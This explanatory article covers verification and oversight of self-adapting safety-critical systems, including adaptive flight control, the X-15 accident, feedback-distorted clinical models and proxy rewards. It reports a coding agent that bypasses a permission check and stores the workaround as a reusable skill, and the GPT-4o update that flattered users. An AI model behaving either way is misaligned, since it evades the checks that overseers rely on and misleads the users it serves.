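# Oversight and verification of self-adapting safety-critical systems

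## What counts as a self-adapting safety-critical system

A self-adapting safety-critical system is a machine or program whose failure can kill, injure or do serious damage, and which changes its own behaviour while people are relying on it. Examples include a flight controller that retunes itself after damage to the aircraft, medical software that keeps learning from patients' data, and an AI agent that records what it learns and later acts on it, if its actions can hurt someone. Engineers and regulators approve a system on evidence about how it behaves, but once the system changes its behaviour, that evidence describes an earlier version. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), identified the assumption of safety assurance that this breaks, which is that people can specify, predict and verify correct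 behaviour before operation. They can do so at least roughly for a conventional system in any given configuration and set of conditions, but for an adaptive system they would also need to know its learning history, which has not happened yet when the system is approved.

### Safety, verification and oversight

*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) calls a system safety-critical if its wrong or mistimed action, combined with conditions around it, might contribute to an accident. Its example is a parcel robot that misses the edge of a sidewalk on a busy street and drives into traffic. The same mistake in an empty car park would hurt nobody, so engineers have to assess safety for the whole system in its surroundings and cannot judge it from a component alone. A system is mission-critical if its failure loses the mission. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive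 Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle hunting for mines.

Verification means showing, by proof, analysis or test, that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means showing that those requirements are the right ones. For example, a water heater can meet a requirement to keep its outflow below 90 °C and still scald a child, because the limit is too high. In many industries, makers assemble the results into an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Calinescu and colleagues argue that makers of self-adaptive software must keep adding to this case, with new evidence after each adaptation that the system will continue to operate safely.

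Monitoring is watching a system in operation, and a monitor is a component that does this automatically and detects when a stated condition is about to fail. Oversight is broader because it includes the authority to act on what one sees. A hospital that can watch a model's error rate rise but cannot switch the model off has monitoring but little oversight. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), lists the powers that a device's design should leave to its users: to interpret its outputs, to override or reverse its recommendations, and to interrupt the automation.

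### The adaptation loop

*ActivFORMS* (2019), a paper on building self-adaptive systems from formal models, found no commonly agreed definition of self-adaptation. A workable definition is that a self-adaptive system changes its own parameters, structure or stored knowledge in response to feedback during use. Software engineers usually divide such a system into a managed system, which does the work (such as steering a robot or heating water), and a managing system, which observes and reconfigures the managed one. The standard design for the managing system is a loop of four stages (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge.

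The underwater vehicle of Calinescu and colleagues illustrates the loop. It has several sensors that measure a property such as water salinity. The vehicle's speed affects how likely each sensor is to give an accurate reading, and each reading uses energy. For every 10 metres travelled, the vehicle must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements, and its sensors must use no more than 120 joules.

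1. **Measure.** The managing system collects data from the vehicle and its surroundings and updates its stored model. Suppose one sensor has slowed down.
2. **Evaluate.** It compares the new state with the requirements. If the vehicle will now fall short of 20 measurements, it generates candidate configurations, each a speed together with a choice of which sensors to run.
3. **Choose.** Among the candidates that meet both requirements it takes the one with the lowest cost, where cost = w₁E + w₂/s. Here E is the sensor energy used over 10 metres, s is the speed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ express how much the designers care about saving the battery as against finishing sooner.
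4. **Apply.** It switches the sensors and sets the speed. The vehicle's response then becomes the next round's data.

If the managing system finds no acceptable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle must stop and wait.

The two requirements and the cost formula together form the evaluator, the measure or procedure that determines whether a change counts as an improvement. People wrote this evaluator, and the loop cannot check whether they wrote it well. The loop's first stage is also called a monitor, but it is different from a safety monitor. It supplies data to the adaptation, whereas a safety monitor detects when something is going wrong with the system.

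The vehicle changes only its speed and which of its sensors run. Other systems change a good deal more. Parameters include the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. Structural change can mean inserting new neurons into a network during operation, or a program rewriting its own code as it runs. Stored knowledge has become important with AI agents, programs built around a language model that carry out tasks with tools. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, write the state of such a system at round t as

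S_t = (B_t, A_t, θ_t)

where B is the computing environment, θ the model's parameters, and A everything else that persists: memories, skills, tools, workflows. An updater proposes changes, an evaluator guides the choice among them, and the chosen change turns S_t into S_{t+1}. In some systems the updater and the evaluator can themselves change, and Gong and colleagues reserve the term recursive development for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates. Once the evaluator moves, a score of 95 this month and a score of 90 last month may not be measurements of the same thing.

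Definitions differ on whether a self-adaptive system's changes must be improvements. *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (2019) leans toward requiring improvement. Under its formal definition, a self-adaptive system combined repeatedly with its own previous version produces a sequence of systems that get better at meeting their goals or increase in fitness. Gong and colleagues deliberately do not assume improvement, and in their notation an accepted change is merely one that passed selection. Their approach is better for safety purposes, because a definition that guaranteed improvement would exclude the cases most worth worrying about.

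### Change in the world, change by engineers, change by the system

A system's approval can become outdated even if the system never adapts. Diemert and Weber imagine a city that paints the edges of some sidewalks red to mark no-stopping zones, after which a parcel robot can no longer find the boundary. The robot has not changed since its makers tested it, but it is now more dangerous. IMDRF's draft calls the medical version "data drift", meaning that patients or conditions of use come to differ from those in the model's training data. "Drift" alone means a gradual movement of the system's own parameters or behaviour away from what engineers verified. The two are in tension, because a system that adapts to keep up with a changing world leaves the region that its makers checked.

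Engineers also change systems. They issue a new release with a version number, and before the release there is a moment at which somebody can test it and say no. (Sometimes the wrong engineers do it. Among the risks in IMDRF's draft is that a general-purpose model from another company, built into a medical device, changes and the device gets worse. The device's maker may have released nothing.)

When the system itself makes the change, that moment disappears unless someone builds it in. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* therefore separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing during operation. Assessors can examine a learned system before use, but they cannot qualify every version of a learning one, so any assurance has to address the learning process. An ISO specification for medical devices makes a similar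 distinction between a model that needs retraining after a period of use and one that learns continuously from patient data.

A frozen system is one whose learned behaviour is fixed before use; medical regulators call this "locked". A periodically updated system is a series of frozen systems, each released to replace the last. An online learning system keeps learning in operation, and the changes take effect without a separate release. These distinctions are less clear in real products, and *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* observes that with AI methods, design-time engineering and run-time adaptation increasingly overlap. For example, if a company's servers retrain a model every night and install the result automatically, and neither a person nor a separate test can block the new version, that is online learning even though the updates follow a schedule.

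### Hard cases

An ordinary thermostat measures the room temperature, compares it with a setpoint and switches the heating on or off. Feedback changes its output but never its rule, so it would count as self-adapting only on a loose reading of "changes its behaviour in response to feedback". Wilkinson and colleagues describe adaptive controllers as having a further feedback mechanism, often separate from the ordinary one, which tracks how well the controller is performing and alters its parameters. A thermostat that works out how slowly a particular house warms up, and starts the boiler earlier, has this extra loop. Diemert and Weber accept an adaptive thermostat as self-adaptive, although its autonomy is modest. Its learned timings, unlike anything in the ordinary thermostat, are not covered by prior approval unless the maker has set and tested limits on them.

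The next example is a flight controller that looks up its gains by airspeed. A gain sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. An aircraft needs different gains at different speeds, so engineers work out a table in advance and the controller reads from it in flight. Wilkinson and colleagues class this as non-adaptive. The aircraft's handling changes from minute to minute, but only because airspeed selects a different row; the controller's measured performance never alters the table. Assessors could therefore examine every gain in advance.

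Diemert and Weber count their parcel robot as self-adaptive when it picks from preset profiles for different sidewalks and weather. On the FAA study's account, this looks more like passive selection from a preconfigured set. The classification matters less than it seems, because the robot's approval can cover all of its profiles in advance either way.

A neural network that engineers train and then freeze is also easy to classify. It is not self-adapting, because all its learning happens before approval. Wilkinson and colleagues describe one such network in a fuel gauge by Goodrich and Barron Associates. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes and their sensors respond nonlinearly, so the conventional method needs an enormous lookup table. The developers instead trained a small network on data from a detailed simulation, checked it against separate data, showed mathematically that it stayed well behaved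 between the test points, and fixed the weights. The study also requires engineers to show that they have disabled the updating machinery, so that the gauge cannot become adaptive by accident. A frozen network can still respond badly to an untested input, but that fault was already present at approval.

A model that its maker retrains every month does not change between releases. The FAA roadmap would have each new version go through safety assurance, and it acknowledges that this limits how often the maker can update. If the maker repeats the assurance work for each release, every change to the model goes through approval. Problems can still come from flaws the monthly check doesn't look for and from changes in the world between releases.

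The AI agent with fixed weights is the case most likely to mislead. Someone who asks only whether the model is still training will hear that it is not, and will file the agent with the fuel gauge. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that come across the same workaround, one that bypasses a permission check. One agent produces the unsafe code and keeps nothing. The other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high score for the task, and applies the skill in later work, possibly without retrieving the circumstances in which it first arose. A model trained afterwards on that work may inherit the habit. The weights of the second agent need not have moved at all. Everything it has written to its memory and skill library since approval has escaped approval, and for practical purposes it is an online learner. (Whether it is safety-critical too depends on what it can touch.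 A mistake in a web page's layout is one thing, a mistake in the software of an infusion pump another.)

### How much the approval already covers

A system can adapt itself with very little unapproved change. Diemert and Weber show how the amount can vary with a hypothetical water heater, in which a hazard occurs when the outflow exceeds 90 °C for more than two seconds. A managing system retunes the heater's controller so that the water reaches a new setpoint in under a minute.

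In the mildest version, a separate device measures the outflow temperature and, if it passes 90 °C, closes a valve and cuts the power within two seconds. The heater may retune itself in any way, provided the makers can show that the retuning never interferes with the cut-off. Another version has no cut-off, but the managing system can choose from only ten controller settings, each of which the engineers have shown to be safe in all the conditions the heater is meant for. They could instead permit a continuous range of gains if they could show the whole range to be safe. Such a range is an example of a safe set, meaning the states or parameter values within which engineers have shown a system to be safe. That heater would adapt continuously and never reach a setting that the approval had not covered.

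The engineers' approval gives less assurance when a setting is safe only under certain conditions. One of the heater's settings is aggressive and suits fast-flowing water colder than 2 °C. The engineers have approved the setting, but the managing system judges from its own data whether the inflow is cold and fast enough to use it, so the approval is only as reliable as that judgement. In the last version, a neural network controls the heating, and the managing system may change the network's weights and layers. Nobody could examine all the possible networks beforehand, so the engineers have instead approved a procedure for judging changes, which the heater applies to itself. The managing system runs each candidate network through a set of simulations and installs it if it passes. Diemert and Weber accept that some uncertainty about the network's safety remains because the automated assessment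 has limits.

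## How an adaptive controller can drift into instability

Autopilot designers took up adaptive control in the 1950s, when aircraft began to fly over a range of heights and speeds too wide for one fixed controller setting. An adaptive controller changes only a few numbers, often by a one-line rule, so engineers can calculate much of what it will do. This makes it a good example for studying in detail how a system can become less safe while its measured performance improves.

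### Gain, feedback and stability

A feedback controller acts to reduce the error, which is the difference between what a system is doing and what it should be doing. The gain sets the size of the correction, so with a gain of 2, an error of 3 degrees produces a command of 6. A higher gain usually leaves a smaller error, but only if the correction arrives promptly. Actuators take time to move, and a strong correction that arrives late can push in the wrong direction because the error has already reversed. A loop is stable if it settles again after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows.

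In model-reference adaptive control, the designer writes down a reference model, which is a description of how the system ought to respond. The controller compares the actual response with the model's and uses the difference, e, to change its own gain k. A common rule is

dk/dt = γwe

where w is the signal that the gain multiplies and γ sets the speed of adaptation. If w and e keep having the same sign, the correction has been too weak, and the rule raises the gain. When the error vanishes, the gain stops changing.

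### A controller that improves until it fails

Consider a made-up aircraft whose nose is x degrees above its target. The airframe is unstable, so any error grows by itself, and a bent surface adds a steady push:

dx/dt = x + v + 1

Here v is the effect of the control surfaces. The controller commands −kx, but the command reaches v through two lags of 0.1 seconds each, one in the electronics and one in the hydraulics. The reference model is x = 0, so x is both the signal and the error. With γ = 1, the adaptation rule is dk/dt = x². The gain starts at k = 2.

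Without the lags and the push, this rule is provably sound. The aircraft then follows dx/dt = (1 − k)x. Define V = x²/2 + (k − 2)²/2, a kind of energy that measures how far the error and the gain are from where they should be. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = (1 − k)x² + (k − 2)x² = −x²

V can never rise, so neither x nor k can grow without limit, and the error shrinks to zero. This is a Lyapunov argument, and according to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), it was the basis for the adaptive designs that followed the first rules of thumb. But if the push returns, even without the lags, dV/dt becomes −x² + x, which is positive whenever x is between 0 and 1. The guarantee therefore fails when the error is small and the controller seems to be doing well.

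For any fixed gain k at which the loop is stable, the aircraft settles where the surfaces balance the push, at x = 1/(k − 1). The push therefore keeps the error x from vanishing, and since x² is never negative, k keeps rising. Engineers call this parameter drift.

The lags determine how far k can rise. For a fixed k, the loop's natural motions follow from the roots of

s³ + 19s² + 80s + 100(k − 1) = 0

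and the loop is stable if every root has a negative real part. For a cubic, the Routh–Hurwitz test requires all the coefficients to be positive and the product of the middle two to exceed the last one. That gives k > 1 and 19 × 80 > 100(k − 1), so the loop is stable only for 1 < k < 16.2.

To find out when k reaches the limit, assume that it changes slowly compared with the rest of the loop, so that x always has time to settle at 1/(k − 1). Then dk/dt = 1/(k − 1)², and with k = 2 at the start,

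(k − 1)³ = 1 + 3t

The last column below gives the factor by which the gain could still rise before the loop became unstable.

| Time (s) | Gain k | Error x (degrees) | Factor left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 8.1 |
| 41 | 6 | 0.20 | 2.7 |
| 333 | 11 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| 1,170 | 16.2 | 0.07 | 1.0 |

For nearly twenty minutes, anyone plotting the error sees steady improvement, while the margin shrinks to nothing. (The slow-change assumption is rough in the first second or two, when k rises by about one unit a second, but this shifts the total by only a few seconds. Near the limit, k rises by about 0.004 a second and the assumption is very good.)

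Past 16.2, any small wobble grows into an oscillation with a period of about 0.7 seconds. The oscillation grows slowly at first, but as it gets larger it adds to the average of x², so the gain rises faster and the oscillation grows faster still. The rule cannot lower k. If the gain had stayed fixed at 6, the same push would have held the nose a fifth of a degree off target indefinitely, with no danger of instability.

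### The Rohrs counterexamples and bursting

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved stability for several families of adaptive controllers. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) examined the assumptions behind these proofs. All of the proofs required the designer to know the system's relative degree, which is roughly the number of lag stages minus the number of terms that offset them. Knowing it let designers keep the phase shift in the relevant part of the loop within 90 degrees at every frequency. Real machines don't stay within that limit, because they have unmodelled dynamics (fast behaviour, such as bending or actuator lag, that the designer's equations leave out). They also face disturbances that nobody can measure.

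Rohrs and colleagues traced the trouble to a sequence that all the algorithms shared. The controller multiplies a signal by the error, integrates the product to get the gain, and multiplies the signal by that gain. Suppose the signal is w = b + c sin ω₀t and the error contains a wave of the same frequency, e = a sin(ω₀t + φ). The product of two waves at one frequency generally has an average that isn't zero, so the integral contains the term

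½ac cos φ · t

which grows for as long as the waves last. A bounded error can therefore produce an unbounded gain. The made-up aircraft is a close relative of this case, with a constant error in place of the wave.

An adaptive controller can drift into instability in two ways. The pilot's commands may contain a frequency at which the real system cannot match the reference model, or a disturbance may enter the measured output. The disturbance can have any frequency or even be constant, which the paper describes as its most disconcerting result because extra filtering would not easily deal with it. In a linear controller with fixed gains, a disturbance makes the output less accurate but does not affect the loop's stability. In an adaptive controller, a disturbance can also make the loop unstable, so a loop that passed its tests under one set of disturbances may fail under another.

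It was less clear how far this applied to working controllers. In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) had concluded that existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". In the 1985 version, they limited this conclusion to algorithms implemented exactly as published, and called for research into how the adaptive systems already in use differed from the theoretical ones. The restriction is fair, since they proved that the adaptation mechanism has unlimited gain, but their step from there to an unstable loop is partly heuristic and supported by simulations.

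Control theorists in the same period also described "bursting", in which an adaptive system runs steadily for a long time, oscillates violently, and then settles without intervention. While the system is steady, its signals contain little information about how it responds, so noise can shift the controller's parameters without producing much error. Eventually the parameters reach values that make the loop unstable. The resulting oscillation provides enough information for adaptation to correct them quickly, but once the system settles, the drift resumes. An hour-long test between bursts would show excellent performance and miss the instability.

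One response is to keep the signals informative by deliberately varying the system's inputs, which engineers call excitation. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that enough excitation gives some tolerance to disturbances and modelling errors, but warned that the tolerance may be extremely small. The excitation must also be mostly at low frequencies, because faster inputs can themselves trigger the instability. It may also be unwelcome to passengers or patients.

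### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is a dead zone, which stops adaptation while the error is below a threshold. If the made-up aircraft stops adapting whenever the error is under 0.1 degrees, the gain freezes near 11 after about 333 seconds, and the loop is stable there. However, this leaves a lasting error of 0.1 degrees, and the designer has to know how big the disturbances will be to choose the threshold. A threshold of 0.1 degrees works only for pushes up to about 1.5. With a push of 2 instead of 1, the error would not fall to 0.1 degrees until the gain reached 21, and the loop would already be unstable.

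Alternatively, the designer can cap the gain. A ceiling of 12 keeps this loop stable however large a steady push is, though a larger push causes a larger error. But to choose the ceiling, the designer must know beforehand which gains are safe. The ceiling also limits how well the controller can adapt to severe damage, which is one of the main reasons to want an adaptive controller. If damage cut the effect of the control surfaces to a twentieth, the aircraft would need a gain above 20 to stay in the air, and the ceiling would prevent the gain from rising that far.

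Leakage adds a term that continually pulls the gain back down. With dk/dt = x² − k/1100, the made-up aircraft also settles at a gain of 11. The adaptation never has to switch off, but the balance again depends on the disturbance, and a push of 2 would carry the gain to about 17, past the limit. Leakage also lowers the gain when there is no disturbance. If somebody repairs the bent surface and the push disappears, the error goes to zero and the gain decays, dropping below 1 after about 2,600 seconds, which is too low to stabilize the airframe. The error then grows until it forces the gain back up and the decay starts again, so leakage can cause bursting even though it is meant to prevent drift.

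L1 adaptive control, a newer method named after the mathematical norm in its stability condition, estimates the uncertainty very quickly but passes the resulting command through a low-pass filter, which removes fast components before they reach the actuators. The designer can therefore speed up the estimation without making the command more violent. Hovakimyan, one of the method's developers, describes it as separating adaptation from robustness and lists flight tests with piloted aircraft among its applications. However, the controller can't cancel disturbances faster than the filter allows, the filter adds delay, and choosing the filter requires bounds on how wrong the model might be. When the estimation is very fast, the controller also behaves much like a fixed linear one, so it's unclear how much it still adapts.

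All four repairs require the designer to know something in advance, such as the largest disturbance or the range of safe gains. Theorists have proved many results that assume such knowledge. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (2017), a doctoral thesis at MIT, derives conditions under which all of an adaptive system's signals stay bounded despite unmodelled dynamics. It also finds that where those dynamics have little effect, an adaptive controller can achieve both better accuracy and better robustness margins than a fixed one. A bounded signal can still be dangerous if the bound exceeds what the structure can withstand.

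According to Wilkinson and colleagues, adaptive systems had worked well in industrial plants and missile guidance by 2016, but civil aviation had not used them. Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, judge many adaptive designs infeasible for rockets. They write that the stability analysis is either intractable for realistic models or impossible to reconcile with certification requirements, and that many of the designs don't suit vehicles that flex and are only conditionally stable. The made-up aircraft is also conditionally stable, because it becomes unstable if its gain is too low or too high.

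### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when his X-15 rocket plane, the third built, broke up over California. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The X-15 climbed to the edge of space after release from a B-52 bomber. Low in the atmosphere, a small movement of the tail turned it sharply, but at the top of its climb the tail had no effect and the pilot steered with small rockets called reaction controls.

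Only the third X-15 carried the MH-96, an adaptive system from Minneapolis-Honeywell. It adjusted the gains in pitch, roll and yaw so that the aircraft would respond in the same way everywhere. Its method differed from the rule in the made-up example. As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes it, the system raised each gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, and then tried to hold it there. A filter picked out movement near the frequency at which the loop would start to oscillate. In the notation of Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the gain changer acted on

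y = |filtered command| − k_set

where k_set is the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable oscillation. It lowered the gain when y was positive and raised it otherwise.

Over 65 flights of the MH-96, NASA counted only two lasting failures that affected its performance, and pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. But its measurement of oscillation could be too high or too low. Turbulence, electrical noise or the pilot's stick movements could contain the frequency that the filter passed, which made the gain fall too low. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, which let the gain rise too high. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, and on at least one of them the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value.

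Both errors occurred on Adams's last flight. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the aircraft left the B-52 at 10:30:07, and one minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wing pod began arcing. The arcing put noise into the electrical system for nearly three minutes, which drove the gains down. Low gains would have mattered little in thick air, but the automatic reaction controls switched on only when the average gain reached 90 per cent of its range, and switched off when it fell to 60 per cent. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that those controls therefore stayed off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and that the pilot had no indicator showing this.

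Adams meanwhile was dealing with malfunction lights and a full schedule of experiments. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the aircraft began to drift slowly in heading. At 10:33:05, just past the top of the climb, he switched to a separate stick that worked the reaction controls directly. He apparently misread his attitude indicator, which had two display modes, and turned the nose further from the direction of flight. Twenty seconds later, ground control told him he was in "real good shape". The aircraft was sideways to its path when it went into a spin somewhere between 240,000 and 230,000 feet, at about five times the speed of sound. He reported the spin at 10:34:01.

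Adams came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving. By then the MH-96's gains were at their maximum, because the violent motion and large commands of the spin had masked the signals that normally reduced them. The air was thickening quickly, so the gains should have been falling. At 10:34:37 the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees a second. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so he lost control of both. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up.

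Adaptation therefore contributed to this accident twice. Low gain kept the automatic reaction controls off when they would have resisted the turn, and high gain then started the oscillation that tore the aircraft apart. Other failures were just as necessary. Barshi and colleagues identify a lack of environmental testing for the experiment's equipment, a design and a ground team that did not alert the pilot to the trouble, a confusing display, and a very high workload. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it when there were clear signs of malfunction, and that switching off the MH-96 when Adams took manual control would probably have prevented the oscillation. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) similarly traces the pilot's decisions partly to failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments.

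Thompson and Welsh had reached a similar judgement much earlier. They did not blame the adaptive concept alone, because faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented this oscillation. But they still held it partly responsible, since in theory it should have coped with such practical compromises. They wrote that the system "functioned as designed", but that its designers had not considered this combination of conditions. They also questioned whether the aircraft had needed the adaptive system, given that the X-15s with fixed-gain dampers handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6.

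Dydek and colleagues later simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, modelling the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its flight path, spun, and developed oscillations in the adaptive gain. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. The team then replaced the MH-96 with a modern controller that combines a precalculated schedule of gains with adaptive terms. This controller uses the known limits of the actuators to work out how much of the error comes from saturation, and adapts only to the rest. With it, the simulated aircraft completed the flight, and the team concluded that with today's methods every X-15 flight would have ended safely.

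That conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. The 80 per cent loss was an assumption, and in Thompson and Welsh's account the noise acted mainly on the gain changer and, through it, on the reaction controls. The simulation therefore shows that one set of conditions could have produced a similar crash, and that the replacement controller can withstand those conditions. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) more carefully say that the interplay between controller and aircraft "might have led" to the instability. Their replacement corrects a real weakness of the MH-96, whose gain changer lost track of the oscillation when signals saturated. Their work does not show whether the replacement would also have saved an aircraft flying sideways at Mach 5 with a misread instrument.

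## How learning from its own results can mislead a system

The X-15's gain changer went wrong because noise and saturation corrupted its measurement of oscillation. A system that learns from experience has a broader version of this problem, because its own actions produce much of that experience.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate, and the model keeps learning from patients' records. Learning could make it more dangerous in four ways. Its alerts lead to treatment, so the records gradually stop showing how the treated patients would have fared without an alert. Its makers may reward it for something easy to count, such as how often doctors accept an alert, instead of for patients' health. It may lose the ability to recognise a rare poisoning because no recent patient had one. Or it may store the rule "ignore a low oxygen reading", which was right on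 a ward with faulty sensors, and apply it on a ward where the sensors work.

These faults need different repairs. Data on untreated patients would correct the distorted records, but a model rewarded for accepted alerts would still optimize for acceptance, however good its data were. Regular tests on old poisoning cases would reveal the forgetting but not the oxygen rule, which does harm only where the sensors work.

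### Records that the system's own alerts have changed

Suppose a hospital's model flags 200 patients as high-risk, and 80 of them (40 per cent) would deteriorate without early treatment. Doctors treat all 200 early, and only 20 (10 per cent) deteriorate. After the hospital retrains it on these records, the model predicts a 10 per cent risk for similar patients. This is below the 15 per cent threshold for an alert, so the model stops flagging them. Doctors no longer treat them early, and 80 of the next 200 deteriorate.

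The records were accurate and the retrained model's estimate of 10 per cent matched them exactly, so the model would have passed a test against them. But the hospital needs to know a patient's risk without treatment, and its records show the risk for patients the model has already flagged.

The error does correct itself, but only after patients have come to harm. The 80 deteriorations enter the records, the next retraining puts the risk back at 40 per cent, and the alerts resume until the retraining after that. If the hospital retrains on the latest group alone, every second group goes untreated. Keeping the old records slows the cycle down. If the hospital starts with records of 200 untreated patients and adds each new group, the estimated risk after n treated groups is

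(80 + 20n) / (200 + 200n)

This is 25 per cent after one group, 15 per cent after five, and below the threshold after six. From then on, one group in six goes untreated, and each untreated group has 60 extra deteriorations.

Researchers call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes how this biases updated risk scores. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) gives the example of EuroSCORE2, a cardiac risk score. A version refitted to today's patients would estimate their risk after doctors had seen the existing score and possibly acted on it.

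Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the effect in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. An earlier version, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), describes the procedure. The team divided the records into ten equal periods and trained a model on one period to predict deaths. They simulated its use in the next period by changing some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if doctors had acted on the alert and saved the patient. Then they retrained the model with those changes in place and repeated the process. After each retraining, they reset the alert threshold so that the model would catch 90 per cent of deaths.

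A single retraining reduced the model's specificity, the share of survivors for whom it correctly raises no alert, by between 9 and 39 per cent. In one run, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 even though alerts had saved only 5 per cent of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted. False alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. That run also assumed that 1 per cent of the patients whom the model correctly cleared came to harm through neglect, so successful treatment was not the only cause of the drop. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the hospital example. With a fixed threshold of 15 per cent, they would have missed patients, but the team kept resetting the threshold, so the damage appeared as false alarms instead.

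One model's success can also spoil the data for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicted kidney injury, then built a new model to predict deaths. The new model's specificity was 8 to 15 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, because some patients who would have died after a kidney injury appeared in the records as survivors.

The team tried two repairs, giving the model a record of which patients' predictions had already been acted on and leaving those patients out of the training data. Neither fully restored performance, and the team concluded that no updating method seems to work in every case. Leaving patients out also removes many of the sickest, whose data the model most needs. Another repair is a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom the hospital produces no risk scores, so that their records show what happens without the model. But going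 without scores can harm these patients. In the hospital example, holding out 20 of the 200 would lead to about 8 deteriorations among them instead of 2, and 20 patients would still give only a rough estimate of the risk, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

Alerts can also distort records in the opposite direction. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. If doctors believe the prediction, they may give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The record then appears to confirm the prediction. The team simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care stays, changing a survival to a death whenever the model raised a false alarm and the doctors followed it. The false-alarm rate started at 20 per cent and, when doctors always followed the model, kept rising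 as the model was updated.

Meanwhile the AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, stayed steady. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who dies higher than a randomly chosen patient who survives. The updates moved the boundary between alert and no alert but left the ranking of patients much the same, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the problem. Updating on the newest batch of data alone, the form of online learning that needs the least computation, gave the worst results. Refitting on the past year's data was also among the worst, although earlier research had recommended it for handling a change of record system. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and false alarms generally rose more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement.

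A model's accuracy is hard to interpret once it is in use, because acting on its predictions can change the outcomes they are checked against. An alert that saves a patient is recorded as a false alarm, and a false alarm that leads to a death is recorded as a correct prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) finds that a model can be accurate after deployment and still do harm, and that becoming less able to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that it is helping.

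Freezing the model does not solve the problem, because patients and practices change. In Adam and colleagues' simulation without feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews simulations of the COVID-19 period in which retrained sepsis models outperformed static ones. Vaid and colleagues note that the pandemic also led to a sepsis model being withdrawn from real use. Testing each update helps, but Feng (2020) warns in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* that errors in repeated approvals can add up to a gradual decline known as "bio-creep".

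These estimates of the damage from feedback all come from simulations on old records. In a real hospital, people rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model's advice or how well the treatment will work, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, notes that the effects of a feedback loop may become observable only after a model has been in use for a while, so a short trial could miss them.

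### Rewards for a proxy

A proxy is something easy to measure that usually correlates with what the designers want. A system that learns from a proxy can go wrong even if its data are accurate and complete, because it gets better at scoring well on the proxy, whether or not that achieves the designers' goal.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

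OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

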